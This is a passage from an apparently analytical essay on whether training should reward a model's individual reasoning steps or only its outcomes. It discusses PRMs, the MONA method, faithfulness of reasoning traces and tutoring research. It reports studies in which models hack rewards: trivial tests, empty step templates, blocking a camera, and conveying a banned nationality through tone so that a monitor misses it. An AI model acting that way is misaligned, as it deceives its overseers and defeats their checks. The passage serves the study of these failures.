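VersaPRM, an existing grader meant for many subjects, made little difference or did slight harm. The two PRMs scored the same traces, so a failure to predict outcomes may come from the grader rather than the steps. Success is also hard to interpret, because QwQ-32B had the right answer when it labelled the training steps, and that may have influenced some of its labels. This problem is worse for rollout labels, which define a good step by the outcomes that follow it.

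A step can predict success without being necessary. Suppose a model attempts the fraction problem 200 times. It starts 150 attempts by calling the numerator x, as in Route A, and gets 120 of them right. It starts the other 50 with 2k/5k, as in Route B, and gets 25 right. Attempts that call the numerator x succeed 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, so a system that preferred solutions with that line would become more accurate. But 25 attempts succeeded without the line, and it predicts success only because the model has had more practice with Route A.

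Researchers could get better evidence by deleting a step from a partial solution, letting the model continue many times from there, and checking whether it succeeds less often. A lower success rate would show that the step helps that model at that point, but not that a different model, or the same model taking a different approach, needs it.

A necessary step can also fail to predict a model's score. If one patient in 200 has a dangerous allergy to a drug, a test with 100 patients may well include none who are allergic, and a model that skips the allergy check will then score as well as one that performs it. The reason to require the check is the harm the drug can do, and a correlation in the test data is a poor substitute for knowing about that harm.

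### Does training on the steps help?

A model may learn more when it gets credit for the listed steps, but the result depends heavily on how training uses that credit. Gan and colleagues show this most clearly, because they used the same PRM and the same three stages in several ways. Their seven-billion-parameter model succeeded on a task if its test exposed the bug and stated the correct output. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

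| Reward in training | Successes out of 437 tasks |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 110 (25.2%) |
| Outcome, plus step scores for every attempt | 102 (23.3%) |
| Outcome, plus step scores if the attempt met either goal | 105 (24.0%) |
| Outcome, plus step scores if the attempt met both goals | 121 (27.7%) |
| Outcome, plus the lowest step score, spread over the whole attempt | 117 (26.8%) |

The decomposition looks harmful in the second row alone and effective in the fourth alone. The differences are small, at 8 fewer tasks and 11 more than with outcome rewards alone, so some of this could be chance. The fourth method also beat outcome rewards on two other benchmarks and with a smaller model, which is some evidence that the benefit is real. But the last row suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on giving each step its own reward.

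When every attempt earned step scores, the model learned to exploit them. In one published example, it kept the outline of the expected steps without doing the work, writing "Logical flaw." under the heading for bug analysis and leaving the sections after it empty. Gan and colleagues explain that the PRM had learned to judge meaningful reasoning and behaved unpredictably on empty templates.

The gain in *PRO-Step* is similarly sensitive to the settings. *PRO-Step* used step scores to help choose which steps the model should learn to prefer, and varied the weight given to those scores. Without step scores, the model gave exactly the right answer to 32.7% of questions, averaged over five sets. The figure rose to 34.5% with a weight of 0.3 and 33.4% with a weight of 1.0, but fell to 31.4% with a weight of 0.5. The paper concludes that step scores add something that outcomes can't provide. That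 may be true at the best setting, but one of the three weights did worse than using no step scores, even though the steps themselves had not changed.

A training gain can't show that the listed steps are the only good ones, because studies usually compare training with step rewards to training without them. Every variant in the software-testing study used the same three stages, but a model might learn just as well if it worked out what a correct program should do before looking for the bug. FaithMed's general criteria and GUIDER's guideline flows set quite different standards for a good step, and medical models have improved with both. To rank two decompositions, researchers would have to train the same model on each with equal data and computing power, and even then they wouldn't know whether a decomposition they hadn't tried would work better.

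Research on teaching people has the same difficulty. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to either the usual cricothyrotomy lesson or one that used materials from cognitive task analysis interviews with six trauma surgeons. Five surgeons who didn't know which lesson each trainee had attended then watched them operate on a model. The 12 trainees taught with the interview materials averaged 17.75 points out of 19, and the 14 who had the usual lesson averaged 15.14.

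That is a sizeable difference for a small trial, and random assignment makes it much more convincing than a comparison of volunteers. But the 19 points came from a checklist the researchers had built from the same interviews, and the new group had practised with an aid based on that checklist. The usual lesson may have taught a workable procedure that couldn't earn full marks on it. The two groups did not differ significantly on a separate knowledge test. Campbell and colleagues recommend that future studies look at results for patients, such as complication rates. These would be a fairer measure because neither lesson defines them.

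Better teaching materials could also explain part of such gains. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* criticises earlier trials for changing both what the lesson contained and how its designers presented it. In its own analysis, the more specific content mattered more than the presentation. This supports cognitive task analysis as a source of useful detail, but doesn't show that it finds the one correct set of steps.

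### Does a valid solution keep its score?

The rewriting test is most relevant to Route B because it changes the form of a solution while keeping it correct. Researchers would take a solution known to be valid, rewrite it in several ways, and have the grader score all the versions. The table shows how this could work for Route A.

| Change | Example | What a large drop in score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
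| Reword | Call the numerator n instead of x | The grader is matching symbols or phrases |
| Reorder | Call the denominator d, and write x/d = 2/5 before d = 3x − 7 instead of after it | The grader enforces an order that the mathematics doesn't require |
| Merge | Go from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 straight to 5x = 6x − 14 | The grader depends on where the steps begin and end |
| Replace | Use Route B | The grader favours one route |
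| Add an error (as a control) | Write 5x = 6x − 7 and conclude that x = 7 | The grader is working as it should |

The control matters because a grader that passes everything would leave every valid version's score unchanged and so look perfectly fair. A useful grader has to lower the score for the error while keeping the valid versions' scores roughly the same. Many graders give slightly different scores when they mark the same text twice, so researchers would also need to score the unchanged solution several times to measure this variation.

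Some methods fail before anyone trains a model. A grader that multiplies similar step scores handles merged steps badly because it favours the version with fewer lines. The line-matching grader described earlier does much worse because it penalises a correct change of route more than a wrong answer.

Existing studies cover parts of this test. The valid versions that Kim and colleagues generated for TRACE seem mostly to test reordering. Agent Planning Benchmark comes closer to testing a change of route, because it includes both valid plans that follow the reference and valid plans that depart from it. But the two groups of plans were for different tasks, so a gap in a judge's accuracy between them may reflect how hard the tasks were. A paired test would compare two valid plans for the same task.

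*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* reverses the procedure when it compares references, keeping the trace fixed and changing the reference. The paper also says that its scoring needs to get better at handling compressed reasoning and reasoning that means the same thing in different words, which are the merged and reworded versions in the table.

The hardest part of the rewriting test is showing that the new version is valid. If the grader under test makes that judgement, the result is circular. A person can check Route B of the fraction problem in a minute, and a proof checker such as Lean could check the new version for many mathematical problems. There is no such checker for a different route to a diagnosis. Someone would have to find doctors who accept the alternative, and if other doctors rejected it, researchers would again have to decide whether to drop the case.

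## When is it right to require the human route?

Requiring a human route makes most sense when nobody can check the result, or when other people have to check or rely on the reasoning. It is harder to justify as a way of making a model more capable. A grader that requires a human route can insist on the steps a person would take, which rules out Route B if the expert uses Route A, or only on steps a person can follow, which allows both. The best arguments for restricting the route mostly support the second, looser requirement.

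### Tasks with no result to check

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, which was building the research assistant Elicit, argued for AI systems based on "human-understandable task decompositions", with direct supervision of each reasoning step. One of their reasons is that many important tasks don't produce a result in time to learn from it. Nobody can grade a 30-year forecast of a vaccine's effects until the 30 years are up. If developers train only on outcomes, AI will improve faster at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, than at policy and long-range planning.

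People already trust some work because of how it was done. Ought's essay gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan well. The essay also sketches a procedure for deciding whether to take iron supplements. The steps are to clarify the question, search for studies, throw out the irrelevant and badly designed ones, and combine the rest. If none are left, the next step is to relax the question and search again.

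Ought's other reason is that systems can game outcome measures. If tampering with a rating is easier than doing good work, a system good enough at raising its rating will eventually tamper with it. A grader who judges in advance whether each step makes sense doesn't depend on that rating.

An AI system can write the list of steps itself, because "task decomposition is another subtask, after all". It could therefore propose Route B, and people would only have to understand it. But someone still has to judge whether the proposed steps add up to the task, and this is hardest when no outcome will ever show that a step was missing. Ought admits that its own iron procedure is "far from a great process", so a system could follow it perfectly and still give bad advice.

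### Rewarding foresight instead of results

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method along similar lines. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. In MONA, the reward for action i is

r_i + a_i,

where r_i is the immediate reward and a_i is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. Later rewards don't affect it. The model can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's foresight.

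MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn a high reward for something the designer wouldn't want. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests it hadn't seen. The set-up is rather artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

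In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. For example, it described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor rarely found anything to penalise. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality had no effect on its decisions.

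Both training methods used the same step rewards in these experiments, so the models that cheated did so despite process supervision. The difference came from whether the reward for the second step could influence the first. This is good evidence for MONA, but it also shows that step grades alone don't keep a model on the intended route.

The third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can score twice by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the published data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Real overseers aren't perfect, so Heath also trained a model to provide the approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted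 only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training. Because the agent rarely did the task, its lack of cheating is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe.

### What the overseer can appreciate

MONA's overseer must not base approval on what actually happens after an action. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval, the cheating came back. MONA therefore can't use rollout labels such as Math-Shepherd's as its approval.

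Overseers can be more or less strict about routes. In the strictest version, they work out how they would finish the task themselves and approve only actions that help with that plan. An overseer who would use Route A might give no credit for the first steps of Route B. In a looser version, which the researchers expect will often be the right choice, overseers only have to judge how useful an action is. An overseer who would never have thought of writing 2/5 as 2k/5k can still see why it helps.

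Overseers can also consult a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market. This allows more strategies but brings new risks. In the loan task, for example, traders might notice the hidden nationality, predict a high score and raise the approval without saying why.

All these versions would lose some good strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, "Move 37", that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would have struggled to teach that move, because no overseer could have forecast its value. In Go that would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, the overseer may be unable to tell whether an incomprehensible plan is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward, so MONA avoids the exploits by giving up the brilliant plans too.

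In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the advice may need revisiting. They also point out that MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that stores the expected answers. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

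### A readable plan doesn't show where it came from

The main objection is that graders learn little about the computation behind a printed step by approving it. Suppose an agent proposes asking a supplier for a specification. It may have chosen this step because the project needs the information, or because requests like this usually get approved. Training rewards the step equally in either case. If the model does hours of hidden work before each printed step, "process-based" describes only the printed steps, and we can only hope it also applies to the hidden work.

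MONA's designers accept part of this. Their method removes one incentive to cheat over several steps, but a model may pick up longer-term aims in other ways. They cite a 2020 essay in which Richard Ngo doubts the value of short-sighted training because a model may learn to optimise for something on its own. The method also leaves the model with an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

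Despite this objection, training that never rewards an action for its real-world consequences can't directly reinforce deception or resource-gathering because it later proved useful. This is a real benefit, but a much smaller one than knowing what the model is doing.

Ought's proposal goes further than MONA because it would also limit how much uninterpretable computation each component can do. This would leave less room for hidden plans, and probably for useful thinking too. The limit might have to be so tight that the system couldn't do the research people wanted it for.

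### How much capability does it cost?

Requiring the human route could have serious drawbacks for advanced systems, mainly because overseers lack context. An agent that has spent weeks tracing a fault in a large program might propose slowing down one server for an hour. This could be the decisive experiment or a waste of time. An overseer who hasn't followed the work may find this proposal and a hundred similar ones acceptable, but must recognise the best one to teach the agent well. That could mean repeating much of the investigation. The problem would be worst for steps that a model takes to learn something rather than to make visible progress.

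The history of machine learning is another reason to expect that requiring the human route will worsen results. Ought concedes that training a system end to end will almost always do better on any single measure, and calls this history "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". In computer vision and language processing, researchers replaced more structured systems with networks trained end to end. Ought hoped that process-based systems could resist this trend by rejecting changes that made their parts harder to understand. A commenter on the essay asked why anyone running such a system would keep that rule when dropping it would improve the results. DeepSeek-R1 and similar training recipes suggest that the commenter had a point.

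Lightman and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in mathematics. Their PRM selected correct solutions more often than their ORM did, so they described process supervision as having a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. This result can't settle the dispute. Most of the context for a mathematical solution is on the page, and PhD students can judge high-school competition problems reliably. By an agent's third week on a large program, most of the context is elsewhere, and graders can't judge the steps reliably. The experiment also tested how well a grader chose among finished solutions, not what a model would learn to do if trained with that grader.

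More importantly, OpenAI's labellers had no reference solution and were told to accept any reasonable direction, so we can learn very little from the experiment about the drawbacks of requiring one particular route. The advantage of grading steps isn't universal even in mathematics, since DeepMind's two training methods produced nearly equal final-answer error rates.

How much is lost by requiring the human route also depends on how well success is measured. In the programming experiment, MONA scored lower on the measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. In the loan experiment, its lower score was what the designers wanted. People who expect to lose a lot tend to have in mind tasks where the measure is sound and the overseer is the weak point, while those who expect to lose little or nothing tend to worry more about the measure.

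### Does grading each step save data?

Another argument for process supervision is that more precise feedback should let a model learn from fewer examples. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that this advantage is limited under certain conditions. In those cases, learning from outcomes is harder than learning from step rewards by at most a factor that grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of steps.

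Their main result concerns a fixed set of recorded attempts, each H steps long. Every step has a true reward. Process data show all the rewards, while outcome data show only their sum. The researchers fit a model of the step rewards so that its predictions add up to the recorded totals, use it to fill in the missing rewards, and then run any algorithm designed for process data. The error in estimating how well a policy performs is at most of the order of

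H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n),

where n is the number of recorded attempts, K is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails, and C measures how well the data cover the policy's behaviour.

More precisely, C is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some situation and how often the recorded attempts do. In a simple setting from *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), each step has two possible actions, the recorded attempts choose between them at random, and the situation is just the step number. A policy with a fixed choice for each step makes that choice twice as often as the recorded attempts do, so C is 2. But any particular sequence of 20 choices turns up only about once in a million attempts. Outcome learning would be hopeless if the data had to cover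 whole sequences, but the theorem shows that covering single steps is enough.

This is surprising because errors in the estimated step rewards could cancel out, with one step 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situation and then continuing in different ways. An error before that point would have to cancel against the errors in every continuation, which it can't do if the continuations vary much.

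Language models don't fit this picture well. The "situation" is usually the entire text so far, so two different solutions never pass through the same one. Routes A and B remain separate even after both have reached 14. The researchers note, in discussing a common training method, that C then becomes roughly as large as the ratio for whole sequences. This makes the guarantee much weaker, although the standard guarantees for process supervision also depend on C and weaken as well.

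The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the step rewards add up to the outcome. Marks for correctness generally don't add up this way, since a solution with a wrong step can still end in the right answer. The factor of H^(3/2) in the error also becomes a factor of H³ in the amount of data, which is 8,000 for a 20-step solution. This is a worst-case bound, and methods that use step rewards have such factors too, but "no harder" still allows a difference in data large enough to matter to someone paying for it.

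These results depend on the assumptions. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied models that gather their own data. They again found that learning from outcomes is efficient under certain conditions, but they also constructed a two-step problem where it needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward function. With step rewards, the amount grows roughly with the square of that number.

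*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) counts labelled examples and assumes that no step in a solution is redundant. On that basis, process supervision needs about 6.7 times fewer examples than outcome supervision for 20-step solutions and 21.7 times fewer for 100-step ones. But if a person has to mark all 20 steps of each example, process supervision still requires about three times as many marks.

So efficiency may be a reason to grade steps on some problems, but not to require a human route. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also proved that the progress reward, the change in the chance of success after a step, leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to a worse policy. Developers can therefore derive sound step rewards from outcomes, without a human list of steps. MONA rules out this kind of reward, so anyone who grades steps for both efficiency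 and safety may have to choose between them.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, shows that training on outcomes alone can make a model's written thoughts carry information about which steps are correct. This works better the more closely the outcome depends on the steps. The theorem doesn't affect the argument about control. If a lender wants a model to ignore nationality in a decision, but using it improves the score, more outcome data will only teach the model to use it.

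### What tutoring software shows

Designers of tutoring software have faced the same choice with human learners. Fossati and colleagues (2009) describe two main designs. A model-tracing tutor follows the student's work using rules for correct steps and common mistakes. A constraint-based tutor contains conditions that a solution must meet, each of which can be satisfied, violated or irrelevant at a given point. One constraint for the fraction problem might be that multiplying out a bracket means multiplying every term inside it. Line 5 of Route A satisfies this constraint, the slip violates it, and it is irrelevant to the first line of Route B.

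A model-tracing tutor with a rule for each algebraic operation can accept any sensible combination of those operations, so it doesn't have to require a single route. *A Comparative Analysis of Cognitive Tutoring and Constraint-Based Modeling* compares two versions of a database-design tutor, one using model tracing and the other using constraints, and concludes that the differences are "often more apparent than real".

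In *Does supporting multiple student strategies lead to greater learning and motivation?*, Waalkens, Aleven and Taatgen (2013) tested whether the freedom to use different strategies helps pupils. They randomly assigned pupils at two American schools to one of three versions of an equation-solving tutor, which the pupils used for two hours a day over three days. The table covers the 57 pupils with usable data.

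| Version | What it accepted | Pupils | Familiar equations solved before | Familiar equations solved after | New types solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | The standard method, in one order, with every step shown | 18 | 52% | 64% | 15% |
| Flexible | The standard method with small variations | 16 | 57% | 63% | 28% |
| Multi-strategy | Any reasonable method, with up to 96 paths per equation | 23 | 61% | 66% | 30% |

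The pupils improved on familiar equations overall, but their learning and motivation didn't differ significantly between versions of the tutor. The groups were small enough that a moderate difference could have been missed, and the strict group scored about half as well as the others on new types of equation. Pupils also barely used the extra freedom, so the experiment tested the offer of other strategies more than their use. With the multi-strategy tutor, they chose a different method for only 4% of the simpler equations with brackets and 9% of the harder ones.

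Small variations were common, though. When the tutor allowed it, pupils left out intermediate steps 17% of the time, and they moved terms in a different order in 38% of the longer equations. The strict tutor marked an average of 6.67 valid variations per pupil as wrong, compared with 0.75 for the flexible one. Waalkens and colleagues recommend allowing at least small variations, even for beginners.

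A more recent experiment with university students gives more support for letting students decide which steps to show. In *Static, Dynamic, or Adaptive?* (2026), those who saw only an answer box, with optional steps, earned significantly higher course grades and completed far more problems than those who had to work through the full set of steps. The researchers attribute about 28% of the difference in grades to the extra practice.

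That benefit is unlikely to carry over to AI models, which don't give up on a tutor because it is tedious. Other differences make strictness more harmful for models. Most pupils stuck to the method they had probably learned at school, whereas a model that attempts a problem many times may try several routes, and each low reward makes it less likely to use that route again. The strict tutor also told pupils that their step was mathematically fine but not the standard method, a distinction that a numerical reward can't convey. And the pupils were there partly to learn the standard method, while a model's developer usually cares more about the answer.

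The finding most likely to carry over is that a grader with only one solution path marked valid steps as wrong, even when beginners were solving simple equations by a familiar method.

### Conditions that justify a required route

Auditing justifies requiring steps that the auditor can check, including rules about how clear and how small they must be. It rarely justifies requiring one method, because a competent auditor can check Route B as easily as Route A. Reading the steps may not be enough to find a problem. In the loan experiment, the summaries passed the monitor, and the researchers exposed the problem only by changing the applicant's nationality and seeing whether the decisions changed.

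The need to coordinate can justify requiring particular intermediate results. A commenter on Ought's essay gives the example of a robot arm with one network for vision and another for movement, connected by a shared description of objects. Developers can reuse either network elsewhere as long as both keep to that description. Similarly, a doctor who takes over a patient from a colleague needs to know which tests are complete. In both cases, each side can work as it likes between handovers.

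The law can require or forbid a step regardless of its effect on the result. If the law bars a lender from considering nationality, a decision based on nationality is unlawful even if the loan would have been repaid. A grader should enforce that rule, and developers should update the grader when the law changes. But a legal duty to include or avoid one step doesn't require the model to follow the rest of an expert's route.

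The case for requiring the human route is strongest when nobody can check the outcome, because the steps are then the only thing to judge. Even then, the graders should have some independent reason to trust that route, such as a record of success on similar problems whose answers did become known. Otherwise the requirement may just preserve an expert's mistake. Letting the model try a second route as well also helps. If two routes that share few assumptions lead to the same conclusion, that is some evidence for it, and if they disagree, the graders know to look for an error.

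## What if the model does not reason as people do?

The usefulness of step grading for a model that doesn't reason as people do depends on how its reasoning differs. If the model writes out an unfamiliar argument that people can follow with some effort, graders can still mark its steps, though they may miss the point of a good one. If it writes a familiar-looking argument that isn't what produced its answer, graders are assessing the text and perhaps little else. If it reasons in internal vectors and writes nothing, there are no steps for anyone to read. People often treat these cases as the same, but a remedy for one can be useless for another.

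### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human knowledge of the game, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

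AlphaZero combines a neural network that judges positions with a search that looks ahead. The researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and some worse lines from the same search. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a move) such that

v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every move t.

Here z⁺_t is the activations after move t of the preferred line, and z⁻_t is the activations at the same point in a worse line. The direction v then represents something the preferred line has more of, such as active pieces.

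Most of these directions turned out to be useless or already familiar. The researchers could not teach 97.6% of them to an earlier version of AlphaZero, so they discarded those. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games didn't describe them consistently better than patterns from human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles that required the surviving ideas, which nobody described to them in words. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same ideas.

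| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas tested, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, which seems right because the study had only four participants and no control group. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero.

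One of the puzzles shows why a good step can look bad. AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a black pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to another. The grandmaster made the natural move, straight to the second square. AlphaZero's first move lures the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king and makes a later queen sacrifice work. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. Anyone marking AlphaZero's moves one at a time might call the first a waste, but the grandmaster called it "clever" after seeing the whole line.

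Graders of unfamiliar reasoning should see what a step leads to before they mark it. A standard process reward model (PRM) can't do this, because it scores each step from only the problem and the steps so far.

People may see a model's idea and still reject it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also reports that in the final test the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. They were some of the best players in the world and had just studied the idea. The researchers suspect that the players fell back on familiar strategies. If the grandmasters had been labelling steps, they would have marked AlphaZero's move down.

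### Results that people can check without approving the route

The chess researchers could trust AlphaZero's choice because it plays better than people do. In mathematics, people can sometimes check the result itself, and then they don't need to approve of the steps that led to it.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches or squashes space near a point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible, so two different points can never land in the same place.

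In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional map that breaks this rule. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the result in Isabelle, a formal proof checker. It reports that Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

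A reader can do part of the check by hand. The map sends a point (z₁, z₂, z₃) to a new point whose third coordinate is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃.

At (0, 0, −1/4) this is 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is also 0. The other two coordinates match, so both points map to (−1/4, 0, 0). The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions, and therefore in higher ones. It remains open in two.

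In a blog post called *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described this as "an extremely quick verification". He thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force. For the determinant to be constant, 1,299 coefficients have to vanish, but a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

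A readable explanation of the counterexample came later. A cubic polynomial usually splits into three linear factors, L₁L₂L₃. It can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic in three ways, depending on which factor is separated from the other two. Multiplication sends these three pairs to the same cubic, and the counterexample is a carefully chosen slice of this multiplication map. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric reason why one part of the construction works. Neither the late explanation nor this remaining gap affects whether the conjecture is false. A grader who insisted on a recognisable route to the map would have added nothing to the check and might have rejected the step that mattered.

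In November 2026, Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the zeros of a function linked to the prime numbers. Few results are so quick to confirm. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a traditional paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take someone reading 50 pages a day nearly 14 years to finish.

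People and software shared the work of checking the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four tests: the formal statement must match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code must compile, it must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid. Experts had already vetted the statement. Several independent programs checked the proof, and two of them have been proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

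This is the strictest form of step grading, and it prescribes no route. The precautions against faulty checkers would matter even more in training, where a model could earn rewards by finding a bug in the checker.

Reasoning that people can read may still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page, human-written draft of a proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours.

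Mathematicians still want to know why the Lean proof works. A model could help by writing an explanation, and step grading would suit that task well because an explanation fails if readers can't follow its steps. But the graders would then be judging how well the model explains the theorem, not whether the theorem is true.

### When the trace is not what produced the answer

A trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. This is different from being valid, because a model can write a valid derivation of an answer that it reached in some other way.

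Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to the question. In the fraction problem, they might add that a teacher got 15. If the model answers 14 without the hint and 15 with it, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

The results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites 2025 work by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models disclosed that they had used a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 evaluation by Young, who found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9% across 12 models with downloadable weights. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't show that traces became much more faithful within a year. A person or program also has to judge whether a trace acknowledges the hint, and the score depends on how they judge it, as the title of *Measuring Faithfulness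 Depends on How You Measure* (2026) indicates.

Another test is to corrupt one step of a trace and measure how much the model's answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a study in which steps stopped influencing the answer 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. If that is typical, many of the marks for late steps are for text that does not affect the answer.

Puduppully and colleagues found out how bad a trace can be and still accompany a right answer, though they didn't measure faithfulness. They trained one model on valid traces for iGSM's computer-generated word problems, some on traces with shuffled words and symbols, and others on traces from different problems.

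| Working used in training | Right answers, problems like those in training | Right answers, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| Lightly shuffled (10%) | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| More heavily shuffled (30%) | 98.6% | 27.8% |
| Swapped with another problem's | 81.7% | 17.4% |

The lightly shuffled and swapped versions produced no valid traces. A step grader would have failed every trace, including thousands that came with right answers.

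The two results probably have different explanations. A lightly shuffled trace still contains most of its numbers and names, so the model may be using that information. A swapped trace contains nothing about the problem, so the model must work out the answer some other way. With swapped traces, it solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only 20% of those with fifteen, and on the hardest it did about as well as a program that always answers zero. Written working therefore seems to matter more as problems get longer, at least for models this small.

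Grading the steps of an unfaithful trace can improve the text without changing the computation. Suppose a model has memorized the answer to the fraction problem, 14, from its training data, and then writes out Route A. Every line passes, and training makes the model more likely to write Route A again, but the answer may still come from memory. A model that uses Route B internally could also learn to write Route A if its graders prefer that route. Failing a step can be just as misleading. The calculation behind the nonsensical sentence in DeepMind's face-mask trace may have been sound.

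The marks are still useful when people want the text itself. A pupil learning algebra needs correct working, however the model found the answer. Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also argued in 2025 that traces may be highly informative despite being unfaithful. But anyone who wants to know why a model gave its answer needs other evidence, such as whether the answer changes when the hint or the step is altered.

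### Should training reward the content of traces?

Many safety researchers advise developers not to reward or penalise the content of traces. They want to read traces for signs of misbehaviour, and they worry that a model trained to produce acceptable reasoning will learn to leave out the unacceptable parts. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave this warning in 2025, two years after the company promoted process supervision as a way to get reasoning that people endorse. In the same year, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several laboratories and universities called the opportunity to monitor traces "fragile".

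The advice conflicts directly with process supervision, at least when the graded steps are the model's private working. A grader penalises a bad step to stop the model from reasoning badly, but the model may instead stop writing the step down.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026) described protecting reasoning traces from direct training pressure as current practice. That fits the outcome-based recipes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5. It doesn't show that every laboratory protects traces, or that those that do are doing it for safety. DeepSeek's stated reasons for giving up on process reward models were practical.

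Supporters of process supervision can reply that leaving traces ungraded doesn't keep them faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 finding that standard reinforcement learning on correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. Rewarding brevity can also make traces worse. Anwar and colleagues trained a large open model to shorten its reasoning, and a judge model's rating of how complete and readable its traces were fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of hard science questions. Outcome supervision can therefore degrade traces even when no grader reads them.

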